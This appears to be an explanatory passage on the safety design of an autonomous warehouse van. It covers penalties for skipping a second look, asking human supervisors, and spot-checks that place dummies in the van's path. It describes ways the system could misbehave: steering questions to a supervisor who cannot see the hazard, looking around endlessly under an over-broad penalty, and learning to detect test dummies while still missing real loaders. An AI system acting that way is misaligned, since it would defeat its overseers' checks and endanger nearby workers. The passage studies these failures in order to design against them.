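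Penalties for losing information let the van choose whether to look, but reduce its reward if it doesn't. The right size for the penalty is hard to set. Under the 5% limit, taking the second look reduces the van's reward by about 0.12, so a penalty of 0.2 for skipping it is enough. If the delivery is worth 100 instead of 1, the look reduces the reward by about 1.9, so the same penalty fails when the job is urgent. A penalty that is too broad makes the van look too much. The van loses sight of something whenever it turns, and if every such loss counts, it will spend its time looking around, as Weld and Etzioni feared an agent with a duty to prevent harm would.

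Asking people gives the system information that the van's sensors lack, such as who signed in at the gate. Suppose a supervisor would miss one in 20 people in the van's path, independently of the detector. If the supervisor reports that the path is clear, the risk falls from 2% to about 0.1%. A supervisor who only watches the van's own camera feed adds much less, because the pallets hide the same people from both. The system also should not choose whom to ask or how to word the question, because it might learn to ask somebody who can't see behind the pallets.

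Even a well-placed supervisor may stop checking. With 40 manoeuvres a day and a 2% risk on each, somebody is in the path less than once a day on average, so "clear" is almost always the right answer. If the supervisor starts saying "clear" without looking, the risk goes back up to 2%, while the van's software still calculates 0.1%.

The site can check whether the van or the supervisor misses people by occasionally placing a dummy in the van's path and recording whether either notices it. Because the site knows the dummy is there, the test can expose avoidance, bias and neglect. The dummies have to produce sensor readings similar enough to those of people, and their positions have to vary, or the system may learn to find dummies while still missing loaders.
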